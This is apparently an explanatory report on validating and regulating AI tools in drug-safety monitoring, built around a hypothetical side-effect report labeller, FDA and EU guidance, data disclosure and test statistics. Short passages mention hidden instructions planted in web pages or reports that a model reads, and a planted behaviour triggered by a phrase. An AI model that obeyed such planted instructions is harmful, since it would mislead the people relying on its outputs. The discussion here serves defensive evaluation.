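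Tests on retracted papers show how retrieval can still fail. Thelwall makes an exception for models that can check online and do so. Yet *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* tested nine free AI tools on 15 retracted articles, and the best, ChatGPT 5, handled only eight correctly. Consensus, SciSpace and ScienceOS, all marketed for scientific work, did particularly badly, and none of them produced a single fully correct set of answers. Finding an article through search doesn't help unless the tool also checks whether the journal has retracted it.

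Retrieval also brings in new text that somebody may have tampered with. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* warns that a web page or clinical note can contain hidden instructions to the model, and that this is often a more pressing problem than poisoned training data for tools that retrieve documents. The labeller is exposed to such instructions even without retrieval, since every report it reads comes from outside the company.

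### What an accuracy test would reveal

In an ordinary accuracy test, the company would run the labeller on old reports and count how often its labels match the recorded ones. This works well for frequent errors. If alarming web pages in the training data had led the labeller to mark most mild rashes "serious", a few hundred reports would be enough to reveal the error, even if the company didn't know the cause.

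Tests can easily miss rare errors. If a fault affects one report in 1,000, a test with 500 reports has a 61% chance of containing no such case. A planted behaviour triggered by a particular phrase will not appear unless the test happens to include that phrase. For written answers, an accuracy score also counts "I don't know" and an invented fact as equally wrong, so it doesn't show whether a model tends to withhold answers or make them up. The score may also be too high because the test questions were in the training text.

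An accuracy test can even favour the worse model if the recorded labels contain the same mistakes as the training data. Suppose 3% of the test reports describe overnight admissions and staff marked 60% of these "not serious". One labeller has learned the mistake and marks all of them "not serious". Another follows the law and marks all of them "serious". Both label every other report correctly, and staff labelled those correctly too. The score is then:

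> share of other reports + share of overnight admissions × agreement with staff

The mistaken labeller scores 97% + 3% × 0.6 = 98.8%, and the correct one scores 97% + 3% × 0.4 = 98.2%. In much the same way, a test against cost records would have made the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied look better than it was. To avoid this, the company can ask a pharmacist who has not seen the old labels to apply the legal definition to each test report. If the pharmacist's labels are right, the mistaken labeller scores 97% against them and the correct one scores 100%.

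## What data disclosure can and cannot show

In its 2025 draft guidance, the FDA asks drug sponsors that use a pretrained model to specify the pretraining dataset and explain how they obtained the model. Sponsors can explain how they obtained it because they have a contract with the supplier, but they usually can't specify the dataset because most suppliers keep it secret, even those that publish their models' parameters.

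Suppliers of foundation models vary in how much they reveal about training data, as Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes. To answer the FDA accurately, a company would often have to give the model's name and version and the supplier's public summary of its data, then admit that it doesn't know the rest.

### What suppliers have to publish

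Gebru and colleagues proposed a detailed form of disclosure in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). A datasheet is a voluntary questionnaire that a dataset's creators fill in for its users. It covers why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, and which uses it is suited to.

The EU's AI Act requires suppliers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and suppliers of models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

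California's training data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems offered to the public in California to post a high-level summary of their datasets on their websites, but does not specify a format.

| Item | Datasheet | EU summary | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Yes | Main datasets and largest web domains | Sources or owners of the datasets |
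| Amount of data | Yes | A broad range for each type of data | Number of data points, which may be a range |
| Collection dates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright and licences | Yes | Measures to respect copyright owners' opt-outs | Whether the data include protected works, and whether the developer bought or licensed the data |
| Personal data | Yes | Whether the supplier used its own users' data | Whether the data include any |
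| Text generated by other models | No separate question | Yes | Yes |
| Cleaning and filtering | Yes | Mainly the removal of illegal content | Yes |
| Known errors and gaps | Yes | No | No |
| Access to the data | No | No | No |

Only the datasheet includes a question about errors, which matter most to someone judging whether data are fit for use. The drug company could complete a datasheet for its ten thousand side-effect reports, but a supplier with trillions of tokens could answer the question about errors only in general terms, because nobody has checked the tokens.

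The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much major developers disclose. The average score in the December 2025 edition was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The index had changed its indicators and added companies, so the fall does not mean that each company became more secretive. The edition also came out before AB 2013 took effect and before the EU could impose fines under its own law, so it is little evidence of how well either law works.

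### A confidential file at the FDA

A supplier might give a regulator information that it won't publish. In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA's device centre asks whether suppliers could voluntarily submit files about their foundation models through its existing device master file programme. With the supplier's permission, a device maker could refer to the file in its own application. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that FDA reviewers could then consider the information without the supplier having to disclose it to the public or the device maker.

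According to Hall Render, a file could describe the model's architecture, the origins of its training data, its supported uses, and its known limitations and ways of failing. It could also include the model's results on health-related benchmarks and for patient subgroups, its safety guardrails, the supplier's commitments about updates, and whether audit logs are available. Several device makers could refer to the same file instead of each submitting the same information.

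The file would not authorise the model for any medical use. Each device maker would still have to show that its own device is safe and effective. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that this means evaluating the finished device, not the foundation model.

Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compares the idea to an FDA arrangement that lets the maker of a gel capsule keep its ingredients secret from the drug company but not from the agency. The comparison explains the procedure well, but it could make the file seem more informative than it would be. Chemists can predict a lot about a capsule from its ingredients, but nobody can predict as much about a language model from a description of its training data.

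The proposal wouldn't help the drug company directly, since its labeller is not a medical device. The FDA invited similar files for drugs in January 2025. Covington (2025) describes these "model master files" as confidential submissions about computer models and simulations that makers of generic drugs use. The notice doesn't use the term "artificial intelligence". The company also generally doesn't submit documentation of its safety monitoring, so it would have no application in which to refer to such a file.

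According to the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* page, the discussion paper does not address whether the agency would need new legal powers. Lenz (*Regulating a Moving Target*, 2026) thinks the paper's suggestions for the period before a device goes on sale fit existing processes. The head of the FDA's digital health centre has said the goal is "formal policy guidance", according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Covington warns the guidance could take months or several years.

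The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports judging a device by how well it performs specific tasks under its intended conditions of use. The Chamber represents both device makers and suppliers of foundation models. Its position implies that information about the foundation model can supplement a test of the device but can't replace it.

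After an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024, commenters disagreed about whether new rules were needed. The device industry group AdvaMed argued that the agency's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted it to update its procedures for generative AI (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

The main weakness of the master file is that it would be voluntary. Medical devices are a small market for a large AI company, which may see little benefit in giving a regulator a detailed account of its data. Device makers could create an incentive by preferring suppliers that have submitted a master file.

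### Three gaps between disclosure and its aims

In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that current disclosure laws often fail to achieve their aims. They describe three fallacies, each of which comes from overlooking a gap between publishing information and achieving something with it.

Shen and colleagues use the term "specification gap" for the mismatch between a law's aims and the information it requires. A description of the sources and cleaning steps may be enough to show whether a developer tried to improve its data. To judge whether the data represent a particular group of people, an auditor needs a large random sample or the whole dataset. To find out whether the data included a particular document, the auditor needs a search tool, such as OLMoTrace for the OLMo models. According to Shen and colleagues, no current policy requires developers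 to offer one. The AI Act will require training data for high-risk systems to be sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, but a public summary doesn't let an outsider check either property.

The enforcement gap arises when nobody makes developers disclose or checks whether their disclosures are true. California's AB 2013 assigns no agency to enforce it. Shen and colleagues expect the state's attorney general to rely on a general law against unfair competition, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A developer in California might therefore risk a small penalty rather than publish information that could help copyright owners sue it. In the EU, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

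Checking a disclosure is difficult even for a well-funded agency. A model may have memorised a text without reproducing it, and it can produce a passage word for word even if that passage wasn't in its training data, so an auditor can't reliably tell from a model's answers which documents its developer used. Shen and colleagues compare these disclosures with food labels, which are much easier to check. When the FDA tested random samples in 1994, it found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet US food regulators later abandoned random sampling.

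Disclosing true and relevant information may still change nothing, which Shen and colleagues call the impact gap. Consumers may not understand the information, or may have no better product to choose because most developers train on as much of the internet as they can. Developers can also comply with disclosure rules by using a phrase as vague as "publicly available online content". When US law made food companies declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because companies were less likely to be penalized for over-reporting than for under-reporting.

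Disclosure has changed companies' behaviour in other fields. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites a study finding that British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the UK required them to report emissions. But emissions are reported as a number that investors can compare between companies and over time, and there is no comparable number for the quality of training data.

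I think the impact gap is the least serious of the three for medicines and devices, because FDA reviewers have more expertise than consumers and can ask a device maker for more evidence or refuse its application. The other two gaps remain even for expert readers. A master file could contain more than a public summary, but unless reviewers could examine the data themselves, they would still largely have to trust the supplier's description of it.

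### Predicting the labeller's mistakes from its sources

Suppose the supplier publishes an accurate list of its sources, with 60% of the text from web pages, 15% from computer code, 15% from books and 10% from scientific papers. The labeller then mislabels 40 of 1,000 new reports. A reviewer who has the list and the reports, but not the correct labels, tries to pick out those 40.

The list cannot help her choose which reports to check, because it is the same for every report. If she picked 40 at random, she would expect to find one or two of the mistakes. She could do better by picking vague or oddly worded reports, but she wouldn't need the list for that.

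A longer list of the supplier's sources would still not show errors that a model learns in fine-tuning. Suppose two companies build labellers on the same foundation model. One fine-tunes it on correctly labelled reports, and the other on reports in which staff wrongly marked most overnight admissions "not serious". The supplier's list is the same for both labellers, but only the second has learned to get these admissions wrong.

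A reviewer might still use a list of web domains to decide what to test. If the list included many hospital billing sites, the reviewer might try the labeller on reports of overnight stays for observation. But the labeller might label those reports correctly, because training can compensate for faults in the data. For example, Shen and colleagues point out that developers can offset gaps in a dataset by giving some examples more weight in training. They conclude that representative data are neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model.

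The company's fine-tuning reports would be far more useful to her. If 300 of the ten thousand reports describe overnight admissions and staff mislabelled 180 of them, a random sample of 500 reports should contain about 15 overnight admissions, nine of them mislabelled. She could then predict that the labeller will often put overnight admissions in the slow queue, and check this on new reports.

### Defects that disclosure can reveal

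Disclosure can also help her judge whether an accuracy test was fair. Suppose the company tested the labeller on 500 reports, and 200 of them came from published case reports that were also in the pretraining data. If the labeller got 99% of those right and 90% of the other 300, its overall score would be 93.6%. The 90% would be a better guide to how it will do on new reports, but nobody could calculate it without knowing which reports were in the pretraining data.

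To check for overlap directly, the company would need to search the supplier's data, which developers don't have to allow. It can more easily use the collection dates in the EU and California summaries, because reports written after the supplier stopped collecting data can't have been in the pretraining text. The company should also find out whether the supplier trains on its customers' prompts. If it does, test reports sent to the current model might end up in the next model's training data.

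A summary can also expose large omissions. If the supplier states that it removed nearly all text that wasn't in English, the company has a good reason to test the labeller on reports in Spanish, because a test on English reports alone would not reveal any problem with Spanish ones. Smaller omissions are harder to find this way, since a category such as "web pages" could include text by almost anyone.

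Accuracy tests can't detect legal defects in training data. A labeller could get every report right even if its supplier had trained the model on patients' records without their consent, or on journals it had no licence to use. AB 2013 does require developers to state whether their data include personal information or copyrighted works. If a court or regulator made the supplier withdraw the model because of a legal defect, the company would have to replace it and test the labeller again.

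Hall Render advises companies that depend on another company's foundation model to review their contractual rights to transparency, audits and notice of updates. The drug company could ask its supplier when data collection ended, which languages the data cover and whether it trains on customers' prompts. The supplier can answer these questions without handing over its dataset.

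## Defining the intended use and its risk

The supplier would give every customer the same answers, but how good a model needs to be depends on how the customer uses it. In its 2025 draft guidance, the FDA therefore asks sponsors to establish a model's credibility for one context of use at a time. Credibility means trust in the model's performance, based on evidence. The context of use is the model's role and scope in answering one defined question.

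A model's accuracy depends partly on the text it reads. Suppose the labeller gets 98% of doctors' letters right and 85% of patients' messages. If doctors write 90% of the reports and patients write the rest, it will be right 96.7% of the time. If doctors write only 20%, the same model will be right 87.6% of the time. The harm from a mistake also depends on how the labels are used. A wrong label would do little harm if the company used the same labels only to choose examples for a staff training course.

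In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a real case in which a European drug company used an AI tool to rate the risk of deviations, which are departures from its manufacturing procedures. The tool was trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but the company also used it at a packaging site. When an event's description lacked words from the training data, such as "sterile", the tool rated the event low or medium risk, even though some of these events were high-risk. The quality team approved every rating because each one looked plausible. Bhandari and the company noticed the pattern only when they compared several months of ratings by site. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site.

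The FDA applies the same reasoning to laboratory and computer methods that replace animal tests. According to National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026), the agency asks in its March 2026 draft guidance which specific decision such a method is meant to support. The FDA also publishes a database of past uses, but warns that having considered a method before does not amount to general approval.

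### The seven steps

The 2025 draft sets out seven steps for deciding whether to trust a model in one context of use:

1. Define the question of interest, which is the specific question, decision or concern that the model addresses. For the labeller, it could be "Does this report describe a serious event?"
2. Define the context of use, including what the model does, how people will use its output, and what other information they will use with it.
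3. Assess the model risk.
4. Write a plan for establishing the model's credibility. The plan describes the model, its data, its training and how the company will evaluate it.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results in a report, including any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

The risk assessment comes before the plan because it determines how much evidence the FDA expects. For some low-risk models, the agency may ask for very little of the information listed under step 4. For high-risk models, it may ask for all of that information and more, and it expects stricter criteria for acceptable performance.

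The ideas behind the first three steps come from V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). "V&V" stands for verification, which means checking that the software solves a model's equations correctly, and validation, which means comparing the model's results with reality. ASME wrote the standard for physics-based models of medical devices, such as a simulation of the stress on an artificial heart valve. An expert can compare the equations in such a model with known physics, which nobody can do for the labeller. But the FDA took only the high-level concepts of the question of interest, the context of use and model risk from the standard, and applying them doesn't require understanding how the model calculates its output.

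The list under step 4 suits a language model less well. The FDA asks sponsors to describe the model's features, meaning measurable properties such as a patient's age or laboratory values. The labeller's input is free text, so it has no such features to list. The FDA also asks about the model's parameters, which a company that rents its model has never seen. The words "as applicable" let sponsors leave out items that don't fit, but the draft has no separate list for language models.

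The FDA strongly encourages sponsors to discuss the risk rating and the plan with it before they carry out the plan. Drug-safety monitoring after a product goes on sale is an exception. Companies generally keep their documentation for this work in-house, and they may complete all seven steps without consulting the agency first. They can discuss AI in this area through the FDA's Emerging Drug Safety Technology Program, but the program does not advise on compliance with the safety-monitoring rules. The drug company may therefore rate the risk of its own labeller, and an inspector may be the first outsider to read its reasons.

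### Model influence and decision consequence

The FDA defines model risk as the possibility that a model's output leads to a wrong decision and causes harm, and adds that it is "not risk intrinsic to the model". Model risk combines two factors and rises with either. Model influence is how much the output contributes to answering the question, compared with the other evidence. Decision consequence is how significant the harm from a wrong decision would be, and the FDA recommends considering both how severe the harm is and how likely.

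The draft includes two invented examples. In the first, a company is developing Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant was observed as an inpatient for 24 hours after a dose, but the data showed that some were at low risk. The company now wants to use a model to predict each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values, and to send low-risk participants home. The model's influence is high because its prediction alone determines who stays. The consequence of an error is also high because a participant wrongly sent home could have the reaction without access to proper treatment. The FDA therefore rates the model risk as high.

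Drug B is an injectable medicine that comes in vials holding several doses. Its manufacturer wants an AI system to check the fill level of every vial from images. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, for instance if a nurse has to combine vials to get one dose, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a representative sample of vials before releasing a batch, so the FDA rates the model's influence as low and the model risk as medium.

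The two ratings differ only because of the extra measurement, and how much protection that gives depends on the fault. Any sample will reveal a machine that underfills a whole batch. But if one vial in 1,000 is underfilled and the manufacturer measures 50, the sample has only about a 5% chance of including it. For isolated faults like this, the manufacturer still depends mostly on the model, so "low" seems to understate the model's influence.

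### Two uses of the same labeller

The FDA has not rated a use like the labeller's in the draft, but the two examples suggest how the company might do it:

| | Only screener | Second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Labels every new report | Labels every report after a member of staff has labelled it |
| Scope | Its label alone decides which queue the report joins | If the labels differ, another member of staff decides |
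| Model influence | High | Low |
| Decision consequence | High | High |
| Model risk | High | Medium |

The consequence is high, although the company might object that one late report of a well-known side effect rarely harms anyone. The labeller reads every report, including the first few about a fatal reaction that nobody has noticed before. If those go into the slow queue, more patients may take the drug before the regulator learns of the danger.

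Adding a human reader can reduce the model's influence, but it doesn't change the consequence, because the FDA wants sponsors to judge the consequence without considering how they use the model. If the FDA rated the labeller as it rated the vial system, the risk would still be medium even if the model had very little influence.

The labeller is equally opaque in both uses because it is the same model, and nobody has learned more about why it gives a particular label. The risk is lower when it is a second reader because a wrong label does less damage. If the labeller is the only screener and wrongly marks the 71-year-old's report "not serious", the report goes into the slow queue. If it makes the same mistake as a second reader, its label conflicts with that of the staff member who noticed the hospital admission, and a colleague decides which is right.

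The labeller's influence can be high even when a person is involved. If staff only confirm its labels, they may approve wrong ones that look plausible, as the quality team did in Bhandari's example. If staff check only the reports that the labeller marks "serious", nobody will notice the serious cases in the slow queue. In both arrangements, the company should probably rate the influence as high. It should also reconsider a low rating if staff start reading less carefully because they expect the labeller to catch their mistakes.

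A low-risk arrangement may also do little good. Suppose staff miss 5% of serious cases and the labeller misses 4%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 0.2% of serious cases. But a labeller trained on the staff's old labels may have learned their mistakes too. If staff also miss every case the labeller misses, 4% of serious cases will still be missed, hardly better than the 5% that staff miss alone. The risk rating concerns the harm the labeller could do, so the company would have to find out separately whether it is worth having as a second reader.

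### If the evidence is not good enough

At step 7, the company or the FDA may decide that the evidence is too weak for the model risk. The FDA lists five possible responses, which the company could apply to a labeller that works as the only screener:

1. Reduce the model's influence by adding other evidence. The company could have staff read every report first.
2. Assess the model more rigorously, or add more development data. It could test the labeller on more reports, or fine-tune it on more.
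3. Introduce controls that reduce the risk. Simple software could send every report containing words such as "died" or "hospital" to the fast queue, whatever the labeller outputs.
4. Change the modelling approach. The model could fill in a form, and ordinary code could apply the legal definition to it.
5. Reject the context of use or revise it. The company could limit the labeller to letters from doctors, or stop using it.

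The company could take any of these measures without being able to explain the labeller's calculation. More testing would give a better estimate of how often the labeller misses hospital admissions, but only a change to the model or the process would reduce the number it misses. The word filter would catch "admitted to hospital overnight" but miss "they kept me in". It would also send reports about hospital visitors to the fast queue, giving staff more to read there.

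### Limits and status of the draft

The draft only makes recommendations, so sponsors may use another approach that satisfies the law. It does not cover drug discovery or uses that only save effort, and it sets no numerical thresholds for high influence or high consequence. The FDA says the rating depends on expertise and judgement, so a company and an inspector could reasonably rate the same labeller differently.

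Cybersecurity is also outside the scope, although the FDA says sponsors should consider it. This omission is important for language models because reports may contain hidden instructions, a danger the company would need to assess separately.

The draft is addressed to sponsors and other interested parties, so the FDA has not committed to following the seven steps for its own tools. Bilodeau cites a count by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, showing that the FDA's reported AI uses rose by 148% between 2024 and 2025. One can still apply the seven steps to those tools. If Elsa summarises hundreds of adverse event reports for a reviewer who has read none of them, its influence on the safety assessment is high. Its influence would be lower if the reviewer had read the reports first and used the summary to check for anything missed.

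The FDA issued the document as a draft on 7 January 2025 and seems not to have published a final version by the end of November 2026.

### Principles shared by the EU and the US

In January 2026, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) published ten guiding principles for using AI in drug development. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* describes them as something companies "can consider", so they create no new duties. At a meeting with industry, the EMA confirmed that it intended the principles for both human and veterinary medicines (EMA, 2026).

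The EMA is still preparing European guidance that is closer to the labeller's job, in the form of questions and answers on AI in drug-safety monitoring. It surveyed interested parties in May 2026. Industry representatives asked the agency to cover validation, performance monitoring, human oversight and what inspectors will expect, according to EMA meeting notes from 2026. The agency plans to publish a draft for consultation in spring 2027.

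### How independently a device acts

The discussion paper that the FDA's device centre published in August 2026 proposes a different pair of factors. According to a law firm's summary, Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), these are how independently the device acts and how severe the harm would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Mintz describes the first factor as a range, from giving information without directing anyone to act, to taking clinical action without a person. A score for a patient's future risk of heart disease would be near the low end, and software that tells a patient to seek emergency care would be further along.

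The second axis closely resembles decision consequence, but independence and model influence can differ. Suppose a phone app tells a patient that her dizziness is "probably mild". The app gives no instruction and takes no action, so it would count as fairly independent only if the FDA considered how people respond to such reassurance. But its influence is high if the patient has no other information. The device centre comes close to this concern when it asks whether devices for patients are riskier than devices for clinicians, because patients may be less able to judge an output. It asks a similar question about generalists and specialists.

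The discussion paper also covers two problems that the 2025 draft's examples do not. A chatbot may begin with general information and become more directive as the conversation continues, so its position on the first axis can change during use. A tool that decides how urgently a patient needs care can do harm by overstating the urgency as well as by understating it. The labeller has the second problem too. If it marked every report "serious", it would not miss any serious cases, but urgent reports would wait behind thousands of reports of mild rashes.

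Arnold & Porter notes that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. Device makers therefore don't have to use the two-axis scheme, and the FDA may never adopt it in this form.

### The EU's draft rules for manufacturing

European regulators took a stricter position in a 2025 draft on AI in medicines manufacturing. The draft, *Annex 22* from the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), is a proposed addition to the rules on good manufacturing practice. PIC/S is an international group of inspection authorities, and it consulted on the draft jointly with the European Commission.

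The draft annex covers critical uses, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It would allow only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. It states that generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications" (GMP is good manufacturing practice). Companies could use them for less critical work if qualified staff took responsibility for checking that the outputs were suitable.

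The draft annex also relies heavily on intended use. A company must describe in detail the model's task and the inputs it may receive, including rare ones, and an expert in the process must approve the description before testing starts. Even an approved description would not make a language model acceptable for a critical use. Suppose the manufacturer of Drug B replaced its image system with a generative model that reads the fill level from photographs. Under the FDA's draft, the risk could remain medium because the manufacturer would still measure a sample from every batch. Under the draft annex, the generative model would be excluded if it had a direct effect on product quality, regardless of what else the manufacturer measured.

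The draft annex bases this exclusion on variable outputs, but it would also exclude language models whose outputs are repeatable. A company that runs its own model can make the outputs repeatable, as Thinking Machines demonstrated. The draft would allow a fixed image classifier with millions of parameters, which may be just as hard to follow step by step. For permitted models, it calls for companies to record which features contributed to each decision during testing, for example with SHAP or LIME. Excluding a model because it is opaque would need a separate argument.

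The EMA is reconsidering the exclusion. The consultation, which ended in October 2025, drew about 1,300 comments, and EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* (2026) reports support for potentially allowing generative models. At a workshop that began on 30 June 2026, the agency asked experts how reliably guardrails (controls that block or flag unacceptable outputs) can catch invented data, and whether some critical decisions are unsuitable for these models even with guardrails and human oversight.

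The EMA had expected to finish the annex by the end of 2026, but its minutes from June 2026 give early 2027 as the publication date. According to Pharmaceutical Online, the annex was still a consultation draft on 4 November. Even a final version would not apply to the labeller, because sorting side-effect reports is not part of manufacturing.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act legally requires suppliers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout a system's life, control the quality of its data, and keep technical documentation and logs. They must also give users instructions, make human oversight possible, and ensure suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Organisations that use the systems must follow the instructions and monitor the systems' operation, among other duties.

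Companies have more time to prepare than the original Act gave them. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports that EU legislators provisionally agreed in May 2026 to postpone the duties for high-risk systems. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, including medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the change took effect on 27 July.

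The Act sorts systems into legal categories instead of having the company weigh influence against consequence. A system can be high-risk because the Act lists its use, such as selecting job applicants, or because it is part of a product that needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do. Influence still matters, because a system with a listed use can fall outside the high-risk category if it only improves the result of work a person has already completed.

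Sorting side-effect reports is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the labeller is not a medical device. The Act's high-risk duties would therefore probably not apply to it, even if it were the only screener. Under the FDA's draft, that use counts as high-risk.

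## Testing a model for its intended use

Nobody can show from a language model's parameters or training data that its labels will be right, so a company that wants to use the labeller as its only screener has to test it. The test should be demanding because this use is high-risk, and the company should design it around the most harmful mistake, which is putting a serious case in the slow queue.

### Choosing the reports and the correct labels

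The company needs to test the labeller on reports like those it will receive in use. It can run the labeller on every report that arrives over three months, say 3,000 of them, while staff sort the reports as before. Staff don't see the labels, so a wrong one does no harm. Engineers call this shadow deployment. The sample has the same mix of doctors' letters, patients' messages and spelling mistakes as the real work.

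Using 300 old reports that staff had marked "serious" would be quicker but would leave out every serious case the staff missed. A labeller trained on their labels may well miss the same cases.

Two pharmacists then apply the legal definition to all 3,000 reports, without seeing each other's labels or the labeller's. At two minutes per report, this takes them 200 hours between them. Suppose they get these results:

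| | Second pharmacist: "serious" | Second pharmacist: "not serious" |
|---|---|---|
| First pharmacist: "serious" | 255 | 45 |
| First pharmacist: "not serious" | 45 | 2,655 |

They agree on 2,910 reports, or 97%, but mostly because so many reports are obviously minor. Of the 300 reports that the first pharmacist marked "serious", the second marked 45, or 15%, "not serious". Cohen's kappa is a common measure that allows for agreement by chance:

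> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Each pharmacist marks one report in ten "serious", so they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of reports by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.97 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement.

A doctor who specialises in drug safety can settle the 90 disputed reports. Suppose she decides that 45 of them are serious, which makes 300 serious reports in all. In its 2025 draft guidance, the FDA asks sponsors to describe the method used to produce such reference answers and to summarise how well it performs. The company should also give the labeller's results separately for the 255 reports that both pharmacists called serious, because missing one of those is clearly a mistake. Missing a disputed report may mean only that the definition of "serious" is unclear.

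### How many serious reports the test needs

Overall accuracy is a bad measure here, because a model that labelled every report "not serious" would be right 90% of the time. The company should measure the miss rate instead:

> miss rate = serious reports labelled "not serious" ÷ all serious reports

Suppose the labeller misses none of the 300. Its true miss rate may still be above zero, since a rare mistake might not turn up in 300 cases. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

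> (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The company can then claim with 95% confidence that the labeller misses at most about 1% of serious cases. Dividing 3 by the number of serious reports gives nearly the same answer. Since only one report in ten is serious, the company needs about 3,000 reports to find 300 serious ones.

If the labeller misses three of the 300, the observed miss rate is 1%, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.2% to 2.9%. The true rate could therefore be much lower than the observed one or almost three times as high. The observed rate alone doesn't show this range, which is why the FDA asks for confidence intervals with all performance estimates.

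The company must also decide in advance which result would be good enough. The FDA gives no number, but one reasonable starting point is how often staff miss serious cases now. Suppose the company requires an upper bound of no more than 1%. A single miss in 300 would then fail the labeller, because the bound would rise to about 1.6%. A larger test can allow a few misses:

| Misses allowed | Serious reports needed | All reports needed | Chance of passing if the true miss rate is 0.2% |
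|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,990 | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 4,730 | 76% |
| 3 | 773 | 7,730 | 93% |

The smallest test would reject nearly half of labellers that are five times better than the limit. A company that expects its labeller to be good may therefore prefer to pay for a larger test.

If the company waited for the results before choosing a limit, it could see three misses and settle on 3%. Trying several versions of the prompt causes a similar problem. A labeller that misses exactly 1% of serious cases has about a 5% chance of passing the smallest test. If the company tried five such labellers, each on a fresh sample, the chance that at least one would pass would be more than one in five.

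The company also needs a limit on false alarms. If the labeller wrongly marks 270 of the 2,700 minor reports "serious", the fast queue will hold 570 reports, nearly half of them minor. The company should base this limit on how many reports its staff can read in time.

The 1% bound also applies only to the whole mix of reports. If 60 of the 300 serious reports came from patients and the labeller missed none of those, the upper bound for patients' reports would be 4.9%. To claim a 1% bound for patients' reports, the company would need about 300 serious ones.

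### Test reports that the model has already seen

A model may score well because it memorized the test reports, if those reports or close copies were in its training data. The FDA says that test data should be independent of the data used to develop the model, for instance by coming from a different clinical trial or health care system.

Reports from the shadow period are new, but they can overlap with the fine-tuning set. The 71-year-old's doctor might send a second letter about her fall a month after the first. If the first letter was in the fine-tuning set, it may influence how the labeller labels the second. The company should therefore exclude test reports about patients in the fine-tuning set, as well as any report it used to improve the prompt.

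Splitting an archive at random into training and test reports doesn't solve this problem. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) point out in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that both sets can contain the same misleading pattern. Suppose staff used to type "urgent" at the top of a report once they had decided it was serious. A labeller trained on the archive could learn to look for that word and do very well on the test reports. It would then fail on new reports, which don't have the word because nobody has read them yet.

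Public benchmarks are more exposed because anyone can copy their questions to a web page that later becomes training text. The FDA's device centre acknowledges this in its August 2026 discussion paper, according to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared. Innolitics reports that the FDA also mentions unrepresentative questions and saturation, where so many models score near the top that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them.

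Memorisation may be one reason most of the models in the 2025 paraphrasing study did worse on reworded questions. One remedy is to keep the test questions secret. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the FDA asks in the discussion paper whether independent organisations could hold secret test sets.

### Tests that measure something else

A model can also do well on new questions and still lack the ability its supplier claims. Mukundan and colleagues cite two 2025 studies by Williams and colleagues on summaries of patients' records. In one, GPT-4 summarised 100 emergency-department visits. Of the summaries, 42% contained hallucinations and 47% left out clinically relevant information, although the researchers rated the average potential harm as low. In the other, GPT-4 Turbo's summaries of hospital stays were more concise and coherent than physicians' summaries, but they were less complete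 and contained more errors.

These models are old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. But the second study shows that a test of coherence could favour the summaries with more errors. An agency that wants to know whether Elsa leaves out important side effects would have to compare its summaries with the original reports and count the omissions.

A similar problem appeared in a 2025 experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students. Students who could use GPT-4 did better than the control group on math practice problems, but worse once they had to work without it. Their practice scores measured what they could do with help rather than what they had learned. A second version with safeguards for tutoring largely avoided the harm.

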